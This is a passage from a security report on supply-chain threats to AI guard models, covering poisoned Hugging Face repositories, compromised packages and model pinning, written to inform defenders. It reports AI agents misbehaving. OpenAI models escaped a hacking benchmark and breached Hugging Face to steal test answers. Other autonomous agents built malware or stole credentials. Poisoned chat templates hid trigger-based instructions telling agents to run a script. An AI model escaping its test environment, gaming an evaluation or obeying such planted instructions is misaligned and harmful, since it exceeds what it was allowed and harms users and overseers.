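The hub's labels are hard to act on for the same reason. Of 8,859 pickle files with a scan result, Hugging Face had marked 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. When a third of scanned files carry a warning, users learn to ignore it, much as users of Claude Code came to approve nearly every request. Another 685 pickle files had no valid result, so a missing warning may just mean that no scan was completed. The most popular of those 685 files belonged to the account that publishes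 IBM's Granite models.

Scanners also miss malicious files. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face containing working malware that PickleScan had not flagged. Karlo Zanki, who wrote up the finding, blamed the scanner's reliance on a list of dangerous functions, which cannot keep up as threats change. ReversingLabs had notified Hugging Face on January 20, and according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*, Hugging Face quickly removed the models and changed the scanner. Zanki thought the two models looked more like a test of a method than an active attack, so the case is little evidence of how many people such files have harmed.

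Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, checks what a file does with a function as well as the function's name. It simulates the loading process without making any risky call, extracts the steps that matter, and uses a language model to judge whether they are a normal part of rebuilding a model. In a test on 92 malicious and 959 harmless files, it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged about seven harmless ones (0.7%). Its F1 score was 0.966, compared with 0.776 for the best existing scanner. The same team assembled the benchmark, partly from attacks it already knew about, and new attacks may be harder to detect. DITTO also relies on an outside language model, by default one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so anyone who uses it to vet a guard model has to trust that outside model too.

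### What a safe format leaves open

A model in a safe format is not necessarily safe, because the format protects only the loading of the weights, not the rest of the repository. Hugging Face contributed one such format, safetensors, to the PyTorch Foundation in 2026. The Linux Foundation's announcement, *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*, credits it with preventing arbitrary code execution, which fairly describes what happens when software reads the weights.

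A model repository can deliver malicious code even when its weights contain none. The June 2026 flaw in Transformers worked through the configuration, and a repository can also include custom code. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the security company JFrog found a malicious repository that had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. GGUF, the format of QuantFactory's compressed Qwen3Guard, stores data rather than pickle instructions, but GGUF files can also be tampered with. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face that month found five with GGUF files that contained a Windows trojan or altered chat templates.

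The file format also doesn't affect the model's verdicts. Someone could take the original Ministral weights, which flagged no violations before Mistral AI turned them into Shieldstral, save them as safetensors and publish them as a guard model. The file would contain no code, and restricted loading, the custom-code permission and pickle scanners would offer no protection.

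## Malicious and impersonating repositories on model hubs

An operator who downloads a guard model from a hub has to trust that the publisher is who they appear to be, that the files match their description, and that the hub delivers the files unaltered. Attackers can exploit any of these assumptions.

In impersonation, an attacker uploads harmful files from an account that resembles a trusted publisher's. The genuine model remains unchanged at its own address, so an operator who reads the address carefully can avoid the fake. In poisoning, the attacker uploads altered files under a plausible name, such as that of a compressed copy of a popular model. Because the attacker isn't posing as another publisher, reading the address doesn't reveal the attack.

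A breach of the hub itself could be more serious, since the attacker might change files in a genuine publisher's repository. To notice the change, an operator would need a record kept outside the hub, such as a hash (a short fingerprint) of the files from before the breach. Someone who steals a publisher's account, or registers an account name the publisher has given up, could do similar damage to that publisher's models.

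### The false Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal data in text. A company might run it alongside a guard model on the same traffic. OpenAI publishes it on Hugging Face as openai/privacy-filter. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a second repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, appeared in early May with a copy of OpenAI's description.

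The security company HiddenLayer identified the fake on May 7 and described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The copied page linked to OpenAI's real documentation, and its text differed from the original only in telling users to download the repository and run a script. The script looked like an ordinary model loader but downloaded and ran malware in the background.

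The malware worked only on Windows. It took screenshots and collected browser passwords and cookies, Discord account data, cryptocurrency wallets, and keys for logging in to other machines. HiddenLayer told anyone who had run the script to wipe the computer and replace every credential stored on it. They also needed to invalidate their browser sessions, because a thief with a session cookie can often skip the second step of a login.

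Servers usually run Linux, where the attack failed, so the people most at risk were developers trying out the model on their own Windows computers. A developer's computer may hold a key for uploading to their company's repositories. An attacker who stole the key could replace a genuine guard model, although nobody has reported that this happened here.

The attacker put the harmful code in a script next to the model files in the fake repository, and did not alter OpenAI's weights. Anyone who downloaded openai/privacy-filter received the real model. The protections for loading a model did not apply to the script because users started it themselves. According to Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI*, HiddenLayer recommended scanning a repository's code, dependency files and install scripts as well as its model files.

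The same attacker had probably been active for at least two weeks. On April 24 an account called anthfu uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script, which fetched its instructions from the same web address. Five of the six had "GGUF" in their names, as compressed copies of models usually do. HiddenLayer also found that the attack shared infrastructure with an earlier campaign that used a fake software package, and thinks the two may be linked.

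HiddenLayer reported the fake Privacy Filter to Hugging Face, which confirmed that it broke the hub's terms. Hugging Face had removed it by May 8, when HiddenLayer last updated its report.

### Downloads and likes as evidence

The fake was a copy of a model that OpenAI offered free under its own name. Before its removal, it reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. Its page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes, all gained in under 18 hours.

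HiddenLayer concluded that the attacker had almost certainly inflated both numbers. The evidence is strongest for the likes. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had usernames made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten (1.5%) fitted neither pattern. Some of the suspect accounts also followed anthfu.

HiddenLayer gives no such breakdown for the downloads, so the evidence that they were inflated is how quickly they accumulated and the evidently fake likes. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and one person can use a program to download the same files many times.

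The number of victims is unknown, because most of the 244,000 downloads may have come from the attacker, and real visitors were harmed only if they ran the script on Windows. But the inflated count put the fake repository at the top of a list that developers browse, which probably brought in some real users.

Popularity is weak evidence that a repository is trustworthy, because an attacker can fake popularity within a day. An operator who wants OpenAI's model can instead follow the link on OpenAI's website, which an attacker cannot change by creating accounts on the hub.

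### Imitations that contained no model

Some fakes don't include a working model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, March 2026) describes a repository presented as Qwen2, an older language model from Alibaba's Qwen team. It held no weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that gave an outsider remote control of the machine that loaded it. When it was reported, the repository had been online for three days and had 108 downloads, and each of the hub's scanners had either found no issue or not yet finished. Hugging Face has since removed it.

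The file's size alone should have raised suspicion. Even Qwen's smallest guard model, with 0.6 billion parameters, needs about 1.2 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is more than 100,000 times the size of the file. An operator can check a file's size on the repository's page before downloading it.

In October the security company Pluto Security reported many imitation Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. One of the most popular contained no neural network, according to the Russian-language news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026).

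The operator of a guard model without weights would soon notice that it returns no verdicts, but only after the malicious code had run. Cryptocurrency mining could also slow a working guard model past its time limit, and a monitor that fails open would then let texts through unchecked.

On November 24 the security company JFrog found an AI agent producing fake models. A new account had published a supposedly fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that contained code for stealing credentials. ThreatRoundup reports that 14 seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had built it and sent that machine's secrets to Hugging Face. The leaked data showed that the agent was called ARTEX and ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and it included the agent's API key and a database password.

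Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published the repository that had no weights and drew no warning from the hub. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

One of the campaign's routes required the user's permission to run custom code, so refusing permission would have stopped it. Blocking suspicious websites would have helped less, because the stolen data travelled through Hugging Face. An operator who isolates a guard model from the network therefore has to block Hugging Face too.

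### The five repositories in Malspark's scan

Malspark, an open-source security project, ran the most complete search of the hub so far. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on November 26 found five malicious ones, from two accounts. Unlike the imitations of Qwen2, these contained working language models.

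An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of them, on November 22 and 24. Each had a Windows remote-control program hidden in a part of the model file that loading software ignores. On November 26 the account changed the chat templates so that the model's output would include a request to run a command that started the program. People who had downloaded the files earlier received the hidden program without the new template, and a test of the model in those first days would have shown nothing odd.

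The other three repositories came from the account timdedid. Their templates added a hidden instruction for AI agents to download and run a script. The instruction could only work on agents with command-line access, and only when the user's message contained a certain phrase.

Neither account had to pose as a known publisher, because both advertised "uncensored" models, which are modified to refuse fewer requests. The original developers rarely offer such versions, so users expect to get them from strangers. An operator who wants a compressed copy of a guard model expects the same if the publisher has released it only at full size, so an unfamiliar account name doesn't look suspicious.

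In both campaigns, the attackers used the templates to take over machines, but the same kind of edit in a guard model could change its verdicts instead.

The five repositories had a total of 2,428 downloads by November 27. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) attributes 1,488 and 458 of these to the two Mir2k models and 482 to the three from timdedid. Düzgün refers to more than 2,400 victims in the title of the report but writes in the text that fewer people may have been affected. Someone who downloaded a Mir2k model also had to run the command before the program could do anything.

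Reports differ on whether the repositories were still available, mainly because they describe different days. Düzgün found all five online on November 27, and a day later Faisal described them as disabled. The best evidence comes from the German site KIberblick, which queried the hub directly on November 29 and found all five disabled (*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, 2026). Hugging Face therefore most likely disabled them on November 27 or 28.

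The takedown did not remove every copy. On November 29 KIberblick found one of timdedid's models still available from Ollama's library, where its page showed 173 downloads. The model's hash matched that of a malicious file in Düzgün's report, so the two files were identical. Disabling a repository also does not remove files that people have already downloaded.

### How rare malicious repositories are

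The tool that Düzgün describes looks for suspicious templates and hidden data in GGUF files. Faisal puts the number of repositories with such files at 226,310, and all five were among them, which is a rate of about one in 45,000. Dividing by the full 3,273,389 gives about one in 655,000, which makes the hub look safer than a scan of GGUF files can show.

The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face, examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them.

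| What the figure counts | Number | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious repositories among all public model repositories (Malspark) | 5 of 3,273,389 | 1.5 |
| Malicious repositories among those with GGUF files (Malspark) | 5 of 226,310 | 22 |
| Models with at least one issue flagged by a scanner (Protect AI) | 51,700 of more than 4 million | just under 13,000 |

The last rate is more than 8,000 times the first. Protect AI's figure covers many file types and includes anything suspicious, while Malspark's covers only files that Düzgün judged malicious. A flag does not prove that a file is malicious, as Hugging Face had marked the 21 harmless files "unsafe". JFrog advertises that its scanner eliminates 96% of the false positives from the hub's existing scanners. This vendor's claim suggests that there are many false positives, but it does not include their share of all flags.

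False alarms are hard to avoid when the thing sought is this rare. Suppose a scanner catches every malicious repository and wrongly flags only 0.7% of harmless ones, the rate that the pickle scanner DITTO achieved in its test. Among 226,310 repositories with five malicious ones, it would raise

0.007 × 226,305 ≈ 1,584

false alarms. Only about one flag in 318 would be correct, so someone would still have to examine each flagged repository by hand.

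Some harmful files may not be part of an attack. In 2024, JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* notes that one of them, goober2, and many others apparently came from KREONET, a South Korean research network, which suggests that security researchers made them.

Malspark's rate could also be far too low, because the scan covers a single day. The two Mir2k models stayed online for between three and six days. If five days were typical and five malicious repositories were usually online, then to replace those removed, one would have to appear each day, or 365 a year. This is a rough illustration, because only two accounts were behind all five. Still, the false Privacy Filter and JFrog's 13 repositories would not have appeared in the November 26 scan, because Hugging Face had already disabled them.

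A scan of public model repositories also leaves out other parts of the hub. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that attackers promoted fake game cheats through 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, which are pages for hosting small applications. The scan excludes Spaces because they are not model repositories, and it does not cover private repositories or other hubs.

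For guard models, the most important omission is that Malspark's tool can't find a change in the weights themselves, though it can find a program hidden after them. The scan therefore provides almost no evidence of how common verdict tampering is.

A rate for the whole hub also does not measure an individual operator's risk. The risk is below average for someone who downloads Granite Guardian from IBM's account and above average for someone who picks an unfamiliar copy from the search results.

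### The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

An attacker who gains control of the hub's own services can tamper with models without creating a convincing fake. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes an early demonstration by HiddenLayer involving the bot that Hugging Face uses to convert models to safetensors, a format meant to make model files safer. The researchers showed that an attacker could imitate the bot and propose changes to any repository whose owner trusted it. The attacker could also have replaced users' models.

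In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16. A malicious dataset caused a dataset-processing machine to run the agent's code. From there, the agent collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind the agent. OpenAI later said that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym, without the classifiers that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity. The models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to find the benchmark's solutions.

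During the response, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the agent's logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

Hugging Face said in its July 16 disclosure that it had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, and that it had checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. On July 27 it published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The timeline's summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, is firmer, stating that the agent had accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected to the benchmark, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets,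 Spaces or packages "were affected".

This is credible because investigators reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions between July 9 and July 13, and all of them fit an attempt to steal test answers. Altering a guard model would not have helped with that. But the reconstruction covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and the company was reporting on its own systems. The agent also reached some of the internal repositories that hold the company's source code. Dubach (2026) notes that the agent may have had the access to make unauthorised changes to released software even if it made none.

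According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face also corrected its account as it learned more, changing the length of the campaign and the description of the datasets. Neither correction concerned public models.

The agent therefore probably did not change any guard model on the hub. Operators who saved a copy or a hash of their model before July 9 can check it by downloading the same revision again and comparing the two. Others have to rely on Hugging Face's investigation or on a hash that the model's publisher keeps outside the hub.

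## Compromised software packages around the guard model

An operator can run an unaltered guard model inside malicious software. Most of the surrounding software comes in packages from public indexes such as the Python Package Index (PyPI), and much of it is by developers the operator has never heard of.

### Packages that nobody chose

A direct dependency is a package that the operator's own program requires, such as the four in IBM's quick-start script. An indirect dependency is one that another package requires. When an operator installs a package, the installer also fetches the packages it requires, then the packages those require, and so on until nothing is missing. If a requirement doesn't fix an exact version, the installer normally takes the newest one that fits. A new release can therefore be running in a monitor within hours, even though nobody at the company requested it.

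SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) lists five AI development tools, including MLflow, CrewAI and DSPy, that can install the model gateway LiteLLM as a dependency. A team that tests its guard model with one of them may have LiteLLM installed without knowing it.

Packages also depend on tools that their users never install. Developers usually release software through a build pipeline, a series of automated jobs that test, scan and upload each new version. The pipeline needs a credential, such as a token for publishing to PyPI under the project's name. An attacker who steals the token can publish a malicious version without changing the project's source code. Attackers got into LiteLLM through a security scanner in its build pipeline. An operator who listed every package on the monitor's machine would find LiteLLM but not the scanner.

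### Guardrails AI, May 2026

Guardrails AI is a Python framework for checking the outputs of language models, and is separate from OpenAI's Guardrails library. At about 6 p.m. Pacific time on May 11, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version, 0.10.1, to PyPI. Security researchers identified it within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the whole project, according to the maintainers' advisory in OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026). The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-45758, with a severity score of 9.6 out of 10.

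The security company SafeDep recovered a copy of 0.10.1 and found that only one file differed from 0.10.0 (*Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages*, 2026). On Linux, the added code fetched a second program from the attacker's server and ran it whenever an application imported the package. Installing the package in a sandbox first would have revealed nothing, because the code did not run during installation. A container with no outgoing network access would have stopped the attack at this stage by blocking the download.

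Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* cites the maintainers' explanation that the attacker stole an employee's access token for GitHub, which hosts the project's code. The attacker used the token to start automated jobs in several of the organisation's repositories, which exposed the secrets needed to publish a release. GitHub's *Hardening repositories against credential theft* describes a similar pattern as common, in which a thief uses a developer's token to add a malicious job to every repository the developer can reach.

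The maintainers told users to return to version 0.10.0 and to treat any machine that had installed 0.10.1 as potentially compromised. Those users needed to replace every credential the machine could reach, including cloud keys and API keys, and check their GitHub accounts for jobs or repositories they had not created. The company invalidated all keys for its Guardrails Hub and Snowglobe services on May 13. NVD's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, also lists version 0.10.2 as safe.

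The advisory limits the danger to installations on May 11, but operators checking their records need to allow for the time zone. At 6 p.m. Pacific time that day, it was 1 a.m. on May 12 in UTC, which many server logs use. The quarantine blocked clean versions along with the malicious one, so anyone rebuilding a monitor during that period had to install Guardrails AI from GitHub.

According to the maintainers, version 0.10.1 sent no requests to their infrastructure, and their logs contained no evidence that anyone had taken user data through their systems. But the malicious code contacted the attacker's server, not Guardrails AI's, so those logs would not have recorded a theft from a customer's computer. SafeDep could not recover the second program before the attacker's site became inaccessible, so its analysis does not establish what that program took.

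The same campaign hit more than 170 packages on npm, the main index for JavaScript, and the Python library for using Mistral AI's models. That library is separate from Shieldstral, Mistral AI's guard model.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway from BerriAI. It forwards applications' requests to OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider, so a single program handles the traffic and holds the API keys for all of them. It can also run guardrails on that traffic. LiteLLM (2026) reported a bug on March 18, with no attacker involved, in which its logs of guardrail results could include customers' API keys in plain text.

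The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a scanner from Aqua Security that developers run in their build pipelines to find known vulnerabilities. Trend Micro calls such scanners uniquely dangerous targets because they need broad read access to whatever they scan, including the settings where pipelines often keep passwords and tokens.

In late February an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a mistake in Trivy's automated jobs and stole a powerful access token, according to SOCRadar. Aqua replaced its credentials on March 1, but not all at once, and the intruder may have seen some of the new ones. On March 19 the group TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious Trivy release, 0.69.4. It also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of trivy-action, which runs the scanner in GitHub's build service, to malicious code. Developers who requested an old version by one of those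 labels received the malicious code instead.

LiteLLM's pipeline ran the compromised Trivy scanner. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) identify three contributing causes in *Security Townhall Updates*: the pipeline did not pin Trivy's version, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and container registries. The scanner could therefore read all of these credentials, although it did not need them.

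On March 24 at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7, followed 13 minutes later by 1.82.8. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when an application used LiteLLM's gateway, while the code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if no program used LiteLLM. Both versions searched for cloud keys, database passwords, login keys for other machines and API keys for AI models, and sent what they found to the attackers.

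FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI, according to the company's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). SOCRadar attributes the discovery to a bug that made the malware start so many processes that machines ran out of memory. Without the bug, the malware might have stayed on PyPI much longer.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the compromised packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Other accounts give longer periods, such as the two to five hours that Wright (2026) estimates in *LiteLLM PyPI Supply Chain Compromise*. The shorter figure has better support, because SOCRadar's timeline places the quarantine at about 11:19 UTC. The longer estimates may include the time until PyPI deleted the files, which it had done by 16:00. LiteLLM tells users to treat any installation up to 16:00 as suspect, which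 is the safer period to check.

Investigators also disagreed about how the releases reached PyPI. The security company CloudSEK wrote in August that LiteLLM's build had "produced and published" them (quoted in Cyber Daily). LiteLLM's evidence suggested that the attackers had bypassed its pipeline and uploaded the files directly. BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the two releases had no matching entries on GitHub, which supports LiteLLM's account. Asked about the conflict by The Hacker News (2026), CloudSEK said the accounts covered different stages of one attack. Most likely, the malicious scanner took a PyPI token from the pipeline and the attackers later used it to upload the files directly.

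The evidence linking the two compromises is stronger. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the malware in Trivy, LiteLLM and a third compromised tool, KICS, contained the same encryption key.

### How many organisations were exposed

On August 11, CloudSEK published a searchable list of more than 2,500 organisations, based on about 434,000 files the attackers had captured. A day later, the security company Hudson Rock released its own count in InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026). Hudson Rock traced 118,829 build-job records in an archive of 433,909 files to 2,488 company domains.

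Neither total counts confirmed victims. CloudSEK told The Hacker News that a high-confidence match means a file came from an organisation's systems, which does not show that anyone used the stolen credentials. Many other files contain working passwords but no company name, so the list also leaves out organisations that lost data.

The totals are even less suitable as counts of LiteLLM's victims, because most of the exposure fits the earlier attack on Trivy. SOCRadar examined the dates in 2,188 of the organisations' records and found that 2,085 (95%) showed data collection before March 24. Neither malicious LiteLLM release existed before that date. The earliest record dates from March 19, 18 minutes after the attackers built the malicious Trivy release. Hudson Rock, however, attributes the data to machines that ran the malicious LiteLLM releases, and GitGuardian's *Inside the LiteLLM Hack*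 (2026) ties the 2,488 organisations to "one 40-minute window".

That leaves 103 organisations whose records begin on or after March 24. Some of the other 2,085 may also have installed LiteLLM, so the number it exposed could be higher.

SOCRadar also estimates that 40 minutes on PyPI meant "hundreds of thousands" of automated installations. Its own figure of 3.4 million downloads a day gives a smaller number:

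3,400,000 × 40 / 1,440 ≈ 94,000

Even that is probably too high, because anyone who had fixed an earlier version would have downloaded that one instead.

CERT-EU, the European Union's cybersecurity service, concluded with high confidence that attackers used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account and take about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data. The AI company Mercor confirmed that the malicious LiteLLM releases had affected it.

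### Who escaped, in March and in October

According to LiteLLM's March report, people who installed LiteLLM from PyPI during the attack without fixing the version could receive a malicious release. This included people who built their own container image that way or used another package that requested LiteLLM without fixing its version. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe because, according to LiteLLM, the image pins its dependencies to exact versions and does not rely on the compromised PyPI packages.

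The comparison favours pinning but does not isolate its effect, because the official image also came through a different channel and the attackers did not replace it. They may have been able to replace it, since the environment that Trivy could read also held credentials for publishing container images.

An attacker did use that channel on October 21, when LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, to PyPI and container registries. GitGuardian traces the attack to May 27, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally put an administrative key in a public repository. The team deleted the file about three hours later but never revoked the key. On October 10 the attacker used it to enter an internal service and obtain a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's organisation. The attacker then stole two more maintainers' tokens, overrode the project's protections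 with the owner's token, and approved the release with one of the others.

GitGuardian found no source linking this attack to the one in March. LiteLLM had already separated the steps of its pipeline and begun replacing long-lived publishing credentials, but an owner's token had enough access to defeat the new controls.

| How the operator obtained LiteLLM | March 24 | October 21 |
|---|---|---|
| From PyPI during the attack, without a fixed version, directly or through another package | Exposed | Exposed |
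| As the official container image during the attack, under a movable label such as "latest" | Safe | Exposed |
| As an earlier version, left unchanged | Safe | Safe |

Pinning the dependencies inside an image protects it from a malicious release of one of them, but does not protect users if the publisher's own pipeline produces a malicious image. Operators who kept an earlier image avoided both attacks.

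### Stolen credentials and unchanged verdicts

The attackers stole credentials. No known public report on the Guardrails AI, Trivy or LiteLLM compromises shows that they changed a guard model's verdicts.

The evidence for Guardrails AI is fairly direct. SafeDep's comparison found that only one file changed between 0.10.0 and 0.10.1, so the framework's checks stayed the same. The evidence for LiteLLM rests on analyses of the malware, which describe a program that steals secrets and spreads to other machines.

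Both LiteLLM releases had malicious code in the file that runs the gateway's server. The code could also have let texts through unchecked or changed a verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". The March malware also installed a backdoor program that waited for further instructions. Analyses of the published packages can't rule out that someone later used this access to interfere with a particular company's screening. Comparing the gateway's decisions with those of a clean installation could reveal such interference, but the published advice to affected users focuses on credentials.

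The attackers most likely chose theft for the money. SOCRadar describes TeamPCP as financially motivated and found a broker offering the campaign's data for sale on Telegram. Credentials are valuable to many buyers, while an altered verdict helps only someone trying to get harmful text past that particular monitor. Intruders who broke into running LiteLLM gateways another way, probably through flaws in the gateway software, had similar aims. Microsoft (2026) observed them collecting secrets and database contents and installing cryptocurrency miners.

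Attackers can later use stolen credentials to tamper with a guard model's verdicts. SOCRadar found tokens for Docker, a common system for building and sharing container images, in the records of 55 organisations. If such a token allows publishing, its holder could replace an image that contains a monitor. Deleting the malicious package does not prevent this, because the thief still has a copy of the token. In July the FBI warned that criminals were likely to use the campaign's stolen credentials long after the original attacks, and told organisations to replace any credentials that the affected systems could have reached.

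## Revision drift, pinning and calibration data

A guard model can start giving different verdicts even if nobody steals a credential or publishes malware. An operator who downloads the model by name may receive files that the publisher has replaced since the operator last tested it. Revision drift is a change in the files delivered under a fixed name, whether from an honest update or tampering. Pinning prevents it by tying the download to one exact revision or file hash.

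### References that can move

Operators can refer to a model's files in several ways, and only hashes always lead to the same contents.

| Reference | What it identifies | Can it deliver something else later? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, such as openai/gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | A repository | Yes. The owner can change the files, and the account can change hands |
| Branch, usually "main" | The newest revision in one line of work | Yes, with every edit |
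| Tag, such as "v1.0" | A revision that the publisher has labelled | Yes. Anyone with write access can move the label |
| Commit hash | One revision, by a 40-character fingerprint of its files and history | Not in practice, though the publisher can delete the revision |
| File hash | The contents of one file, wherever someone stores it | Not in practice |

Tags look permanent, but the attackers who compromised Trivy moved nearly all the version tags of its GitHub action to malicious code.

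According to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*, the hub's software fetches the newest revision of the main branch by default. A developer can override this with the "revision" setting, which accepts a branch, a tag, a proposed edit or a commit hash. Only a commit hash pins the download, and the developer must give it in full because the common seven-character abbreviation does not work. Hugging Face's *Loading models* recommends pinning for models with custom code, since the code may have changed. The hash is listed in the publisher's commit history.

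Operators who have never pinned their guard model can still find out which revision they are running, because the hub's software stores each download in a folder named after its commit hash.

Loading scripts often request the weights and the tokenizer separately, and each request needs its own "revision" setting. The chat template usually comes with the tokenizer, so if a developer pins only the weights, an edit to the template can still reach the monitor and change what it judges.

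Few projects pin their models. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined 401 popular open-source applications as they stood in February 2024 and found that 47 (12%) specified a model version. Some may have used a tag or a branch, so the share with a true pin could be lower.

### What a pin on the weights leaves open

A pin covers one repository, while a monitor usually draws on several.

| Part | Why a pin on the weights does not fix it | What the operator can do |
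|---|---|---|
| Custom code in another repository | The model's configuration can point to program files elsewhere on the hub, which have their own history | Pin the code separately, or keep a reviewed copy |
| An adapter's base model | The adapter's configuration may name its base model without a revision | Pin both the adapter and the base model |
| A compressed copy | The copy is in its maker's repository, where a pin on the original has no effect | Pin the copy and test it as a separate model |
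| A container image | A label such as "latest" moves to each new build | Request the image by its digest, a hash of its contents |
| A hosted model's alias | The provider decides which model answers to the name | Use a fixed version if the provider offers one, and check the scores regularly |

Operators have the least control over hosted models. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documentation of nine companies that serve their own models. All nine offered versioned names, but only five documented a way to request a fixed snapshot, and only two listed the snapshot each alias currently points to. DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one in the company's published safety evaluation.

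Abraham and Bucknall also looked at seven hosts that serve other developers' models. Only Together AI disclosed how far it had compressed each model. Replicate identified each version by a hash of its contents and kept old versions available. A customer could therefore request the exact version they had tested, but would still have to trust Replicate to run it.

Operators who run open weights on their own machines do not depend on a host. But *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that open weights make a stable version possible but do not guarantee it, because the publisher can update or withdraw the model. Operators who keep their own copy of the pinned files can still use them after the publisher deletes the repository.

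### Abandoned account names

When a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, the account name becomes available again. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested what someone else could do with such a name.

Researchers looked for models that the cloud platforms Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Azure AI Foundry still offered, but whose publishers had deleted their accounts. For each platform, they registered an abandoned name, uploaded a test model under the old address, and deployed it through the platform. The test model contained code that gave them access to the machine running it. On Vertex AI they reached a container with limited access, while on Azure they obtained the permissions of the service that ran the model. They removed the code after each demonstration. They also found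 thousands of open-source projects that requested models under names anyone could register.

SC Media noted that the problem may attract less suspicion if the original owner transferred the model before deleting the account, because there is no outage. After a transfer, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so software that uses the old name keeps working. If a stranger then registers the old name and uploads a model under it, the redirect stops and Hugging Face delivers the stranger's files. This could happen to a guard model if a larger company buys the start-up that made it.

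Google received Saraf and Balassiano's report in February 2025 and responded by scanning daily for models whose authors have disappeared. It marks them as unverified, which prevents customers from deploying them on Vertex AI. Saraf and Balassiano also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face but describe no comparable change by either company. In September 2025 they wrote that the risk remained for anyone who requests models by name alone.

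Pinning a model to a full commit hash protects against this substitution because the stranger's repository would not contain the old revision, so the download would fail. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning, keeping a checked copy in storage that the operator controls, and searching a project's code for every model name. A search of only the main program would miss any names in default settings and example notebooks.

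### How often models change without notice

The best measurements are of hosted models. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x", requested one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model has not changed, because the hardware and the other requests being handled at the same time vary. The researchers therefore compared averages over 24 requests and flagged only large, sudden shifts.

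They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. No provider confirmed a particular change. Two declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly, and two did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so some of the 37 changes may not involve a replaced model. The strict cut-off also probably missed smaller changes.

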